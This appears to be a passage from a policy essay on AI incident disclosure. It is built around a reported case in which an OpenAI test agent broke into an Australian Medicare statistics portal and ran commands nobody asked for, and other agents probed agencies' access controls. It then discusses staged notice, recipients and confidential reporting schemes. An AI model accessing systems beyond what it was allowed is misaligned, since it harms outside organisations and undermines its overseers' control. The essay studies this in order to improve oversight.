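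The extra month did not make the first notice reliable. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the public apology said that the model had retrieved some. Other facts are still in dispute, so a company that waited for agreement on them would not yet have given notice. Albanese said the agent wrote data to a government database, while OpenAI says it wrote files. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived versions of the portal and suggested that the files may have been chart images that the portal creates whenever anyone asks for a chart.

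The Australian government also lost time. A daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but finding it took about 35 hours. The agency took 12 days to ask for the briefing and supporting evidence OpenAI had offered. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

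The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, they did not consider its wider implications early.

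A better channel may have been available. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, in which case OpenAI, like the government, had failed to pass the information on internally.

The reaction was severe in tone, but the known consequences for OpenAI have been moderate. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, plans an AI safety regulator and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Some of this would probably have happened no matter how quickly OpenAI had reported, because an AI agent had broken into a government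 system. But ministers complained about the late notice as much as about the breach, and OpenAI could have avoided the complaint about lateness by phoning the government in August.

### Waiting for certainty or giving early notice

Kwon's lesson is probably right for a break-in, but not for everything. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of training and test runs. If an automated search wrongly flagged one run in a million, every billion runs would produce 1,000 false notices, and agencies would soon stop reading them. Early notice can also lead officials to switch off something useful. The Australian government closed the Medicare portal, which was popular with researchers, and moved the data elsewhere. This was a sensible precaution because the flaw was real, but it would have been a waste if the report had been wrong.

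Both points favour a quick human check that the event happened. Neither favours a month spent finding out why. The cost of waiting can be set against its benefit. Let a be the chance that a notice sent now will need correcting, b the same chance after waiting w days, K the cost of a correction, and d the expected harm for each day that the affected party doesn't know. Waiting is better only if

(a − b) × K > d × w

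Suppose a is 40%, b is 20% and a correction costs 10 units. Waiting then saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average. If each day of ignorance costs half a unit, a wait of 29 days costs 14.5. For the wait to pay, the daily harm would have to be below about 0.07 units. (The figures are invented, as in the earlier examples.)

Each day of delay does the most harm when someone else's system has an unfixed vulnerability. It can do almost none when an agent misbehaved only inside its developer's own sandbox and the developer has already shut that sandbox down, unless other developers' systems have the same weakness. A researcher with an odd result of that kind can reasonably take a few weeks to repeat the test.

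The company also has some control over K. Officials will resent a correction if the company first told them confidently that no credentials were taken. If it instead writes "we have not yet checked for credentials" in the first notice, it will have nothing to correct.

Google made a similar choice in 2025, though no breach was involved. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March and published a short document on the model's safety about three weeks later, with fuller test results at the end of April. Google called the first release experimental and said the documentation would come when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British legislators accused it of breaking a pledge, made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, to report publicly on its models' risks. Like OpenAI, Google preferred to wait for a finished document, and its delay was about as long. But unlike OpenAI, which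 was dealing with a breach that had already happened, Google could have held the model back until its test results were written up.

### How staged disclosure works

Staged disclosure avoids most of the choice between speed and accuracy, because a short early notice does not prevent a full report later. It has five steps:

1. Before anything happens, the company and the government exchange the names of people who will answer at any hour.
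2. Within about three days of discovering the event, the company sends a short notice.
3. It preserves the evidence and asks the affected party to do the same.
4. It sends updates on dates it has promised, even if there is nothing new.
5. It sends a final report on causes, corrections and changes.

If OpenAI's internal record of 12 August already held the basic facts, the company could have sent something like this by 14 August:

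> On 19 June, Australian time, one of our test agents got into the non-public part of your Medicare statistics service and ran commands on the server. Nobody told it to. We do not yet know everything it read or wrote. The way in may still be open. We ask you to restrict the service and keep your server logs from June onwards. Our engineer on call can explain to your staff by phone how the agent got in. We will write again on 17 August, even if we have learned nothing more.

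The notice includes no motive and no claim about what the agent did not do. With it, Services Australia would still have had to work out how serious the matter was, but would have had four more weeks to do so.

The agreed contact is more important than it seems. OpenAI used an address that Services Australia had published for security tip-offs, as an outside researcher with no connections would. A company whose models are under discussion with ministers can arrange a better contact. The Australian review recommends secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, which would at least give each side someone who knew whom to call. A yearly drill would show whether the contact details still work.

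How the company labels the event also decides who reads about it. Under the definitions that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, the Medicare breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Services Australia. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to people who deal with vulnerabilities. They checked that the flaw existed and started to fix it, as they would with any tip-off. An email headed "our AI agent broke into your server" might have reached the AI Safety Institute sooner. After a control incident with an outside victim, a company should send notice of both the vulnerability and the control incident.

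If a company delays reporting an incident, the affected organisation may lose evidence, because many organisations delete server logs after a fixed period. An agency that kept logs for 90 days would still have had those of 19 June when OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later, but not when Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, after 95 days. The company's own records matter just as much. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders cannot settle the argument about what the agent wrote.

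Updates need set dates because companies and officials otherwise each wait for the other. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the four affected agencies at different times: Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute heard on the day Australians were reading about the Medicare breach in the news.

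OpenAI's reason was that the institute's case fell below its disclosure threshold, because the agents appeared to have downloaded only public material. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, which is at least a near miss under the federal definitions. A voluntary threshold that counts only successful break-ins excludes the warnings that involve the least harm, and the institute would have wanted to know which controls had held.

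OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents in mid-September, and told the inquiry that it would inform affected organisations faster. It said it had already notified more than 100 worldwide. A voluntary deadline is useful because an employee can cite it when a manager wants to wait another week. But the company can change the deadline or the threshold whenever it likes. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

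### Choosing the recipient

"The government" is many organisations with different powers and temptations. An expert who fears overreaction is usually afraid of one or two of them.

| Recipient | What it can do with a finding | How it may mishandle or misuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected organisation or agency | Close the hole, search and keep its own logs, warn its users | Overlook the notice, or hide the breach to protect itself |
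| Testing institute | Repeat the test, compare it with results from other companies' models, say whether it is new | Sit on it, having no power to act, or soften it to keep its access to companies |
| Regulator | Demand records, order a fix, warn the industry | Punish the company for its honesty, or issue an order far wider than the problem |
| Security service | Judge whether hostile states could do the same, warn operators in secret | Keep the method for its own operations |
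| Legislature | Hold hearings, obtain documents, change the law | Leak the finding, or use it against political opponents |
| Public | Protect themselves, supply outside expertise, press officials to act | Panic, while attackers learn where to look |

An affected party should nearly always be told first, because it can stop the harm and arguments about overreaction don't apply to it. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But telling only the affected party is a poor choice. Services Australia treated the notice as a report of a flaw in one website, and had no particular reason to think about other agencies or what sort of model would do this.

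A technical body should therefore be told at the same time. In Australia that could have been the AI Safety Institute, which found out nine days after the email. It was probably the body best placed to tell ministers that the incident was new in kind, which the government was unsure about, according to the review. A company would also be least afraid to tell an institute that cannot fine anybody. But for the same reason, a company could tell the institute, consider its duty done, and rely on nothing happening. The notice should ask the institute to pass it on to whoever has power over the problem, and give a date by which the company will do so itself.

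Regulators have the powers that companies fear most, such as the one used to issue the order against Fable 5. If the law requires a report, the company must make one. Otherwise, the case for telling a regulator grows with the number of other companies that may have the same problem, since only a regulator can make them all check for it.

Security services have two conflicting jobs. The National Security Agency, for example, protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret for its own use. After losing control of the tool that exploited the flaw, it warned Microsoft in time for a repair in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the repair. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Someone who gives a security service a new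 way for an AI agent to break into computers should expect the service to consider using it. They can give the method to the maker of the vulnerable software instead, and the service can still do its defensive work without it.

Legislatures are slow and leak, but they can oversee an executive that has reasons to stay silent. Outsiders know the Australian timetable because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the government had to table them. If an agency would abuse a finding, a legislative committee with security clearance is often the safest alternative.

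Telling the public is sometimes necessary from the start, because too many people may be at risk to notify one by one. In other cases, it works best to set a publication date and tell officials in advance. If officials know that a company will publish a summary in 60 days, they have a reason to finish their own work by then.

A company could use this table dishonestly by picking the recipient least likely to act and then saying, truthfully, that it had told the government. The public inbox had much the same effect, although nothing suggests that OpenAI chose it for that reason. An expert can test the choice by asking whether the recipient could stop the harm or order someone else to. If not, the finding should go to another recipient.

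### What software flaws show

Security researchers have argued for decades about how soon to disclose flaws. As a compromise, most now tell the software's maker privately, set a deadline and publish when the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. In July 2025 it began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details. This warns users early and gives attackers only a hint about where to look.

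The disclosure deadline exists because makers used to leave reported flaws unfixed. It is harder to apply to AI findings. A maker can repair a server flaw in 90 days, but nobody can promise to fix a model's tendency to use whatever access it finds. For such a finding, the deadline should be for a decision, such as whether to keep using the model, because a fix may take years.

Laws that make companies report flaws to governments have caused the most alarm. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a logging tool used in much of the world's software, and followed the profession's usual practice by telling the volunteers who maintained the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six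 months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the Chinese rule might let the state stockpile flaws for its own hackers. Its evidence was that Chinese groups used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule took effect. The timing is consistent with this, but the groups were also becoming more skilled, and nobody outside China has traced many attacks to the ministry's database.

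The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a similar duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026. Makers must give warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, send fuller details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft. They objected that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws. They said spies and criminals would want to steal the list, and the agencies might use it for surveillance.

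The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on for good security reasons. It also covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so some attackers already know about them. The experts' argument still holds for flaws that attackers aren't yet using, and it is stronger for AI findings, because a reliable way to make an agent escape its sandbox may work on several companies' systems.

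That argument, however, is about what goes into the database. A first notice that leaves out the method would be of little use to a thief, and if officials inspect methods only on the company's premises, the government need not keep a list of them that could be stolen.

### What makes people report candidly

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

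The Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting pilots to report their near misses, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's staff may phone the person who filed a report to ask questions. They then remove anything that identifies the person, return the slip with their name on it, and publish what others can learn from. The scheme has received well over a million reports.

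In return for reporting a violation to NASA within 10 days, pilots usually avoid a fine or suspension if the aviation agency discovers the violation by other means. This protection covers only inadvertent mistakes, and it excludes crimes, accidents and pilots with a recent violation on their record. The agency can still record that the violation happened.

Wei and Heim studied nine reporting schemes in safety-critical industries for their 2025 paper on designing such schemes for AI. They treat whether reports go to a regulator or to a body without regulatory powers as one of the main design decisions, along with whether reporters stay anonymous, whether reporting is mandatory, and what happens after a report. These decisions affect one another. In aviation, for example, few pilots would have trusted a promise of anonymity from the agency that licensed them.

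Aviation's confidential reporting system would be hard to copy for AI in one respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name could be about any of them, but anyone in the AI field could guess which company had lost control of 1,200 agents. Confidentiality would therefore protect the engineer who reported better than it would protect the company. That may be enough to make the system useful, because the engineers see the near misses. In late May, an engineer could have described an odd message board to a body outside OpenAI that collected such reports, without having to prove a danger or accuse a manager.

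For companies, a limit on how officials may use a report is more realistic than anonymity. Australia already has one for cyberattacks, known as "limited use". When a business voluntarily tells the Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an attack, regulators generally cannot use what it said as evidence against it. They can still investigate and get the same facts in other ways. The rapid review recommends exploring similar protection for disclosures of AI incidents and near misses, including disclosures by people other than developers.

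The objection that immunity shields negligence is decisive against a promise never to punish anything a company has reported. It is much weaker against limited use, which prevents the report from being used against the company but still allows its conduct to be punished. Under such a rule, California could still have sued OpenAI over its safeguards, although the state's lawyers would have had to find the missed warnings without OpenAI's help.

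The aviation waiver meets the objection by excluding deliberate violations, but that condition would not work for AI companies. No company intends its agent to break into a Medicare portal, so every such incident would count as inadvertent. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A better condition is that the company took reasonable precautions, which would let the same law protect reports and punish carelessness. The Australian review asks officials to consider a similar test, in the form of an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

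A limited-use rule may still let a careless company escape punishment if the only evidence of negligence is in the company's own report. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many reports would never exist without the rule. It probably is for near misses inside a company's own systems, which outsiders have almost no way of discovering. The rule is harder to justify for a break-in with an outside victim. The victim has logs and a grievance, so officials could learn of the break-in without the company's report, and they give up more by limiting how they can use it.

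The aviation rule about timing is worth copying unchanged. A company would be protected only if it reported within, say, 10 days of discovery. OpenAI took 29 days, so it would not have qualified.

GovAI complains that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and the lack of one may also make people less candid. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents separately from the agency that imposes penalties, and the law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but allows the facts it finds. Witnesses have less to fear from such a body. Companies would also have less reason to make an incident look better in their first notice if they knew that someone else would write the final account.

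### The cryptography notice of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used something close to staged disclosure for the cryptographic weaknesses their unreleased models found. They told the US government first, and their public statement of 5 December did not name any algorithms or describe any methods.

There was no break-in in this case. The danger was the information itself, so the method was far more sensitive than in the Australian case and there was no single victim to notify. Because nearly every organisation that uses the internet was affected, the companies had to tell the public something soon.

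Starting with one government was reasonable, because each extra recipient is another chance of a leak. If each government had a 5% chance of leaking the finding, telling ten at once would carry about a 40% risk of a leak. Starting with one also meant that American officials decided which allies to brief. They briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, as The Record reported in December. That confirmation helped everyone else, who had no method to check and would otherwise have had to rely on the American government and two companies that sell AI models.

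Telling the US government also meant telling the National Security Agency, which breaks codes. The agency could use the weaknesses against foreign systems until their owners replace them, and outsiders would not know. On 2 December it publicly called for faster upgrades, which would shorten the time the weaknesses are useful. That counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep them for itself. But it addressed the call to operators of sensitive American networks, which an agency planning to exploit the weaknesses abroad would also protect first.

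The plan was weakest in the three days between that call and the companies' explanation, when the public had an urgent warning but didn't know the reason for it. A short joint statement from the agency and both companies on 2 December would have revealed no more of the method than the 5 December statement did.

When the companies issued that statement, they said that the newer American encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected. A hospital or a bank could therefore start moving to those standards without knowing which of its current algorithms was weak.
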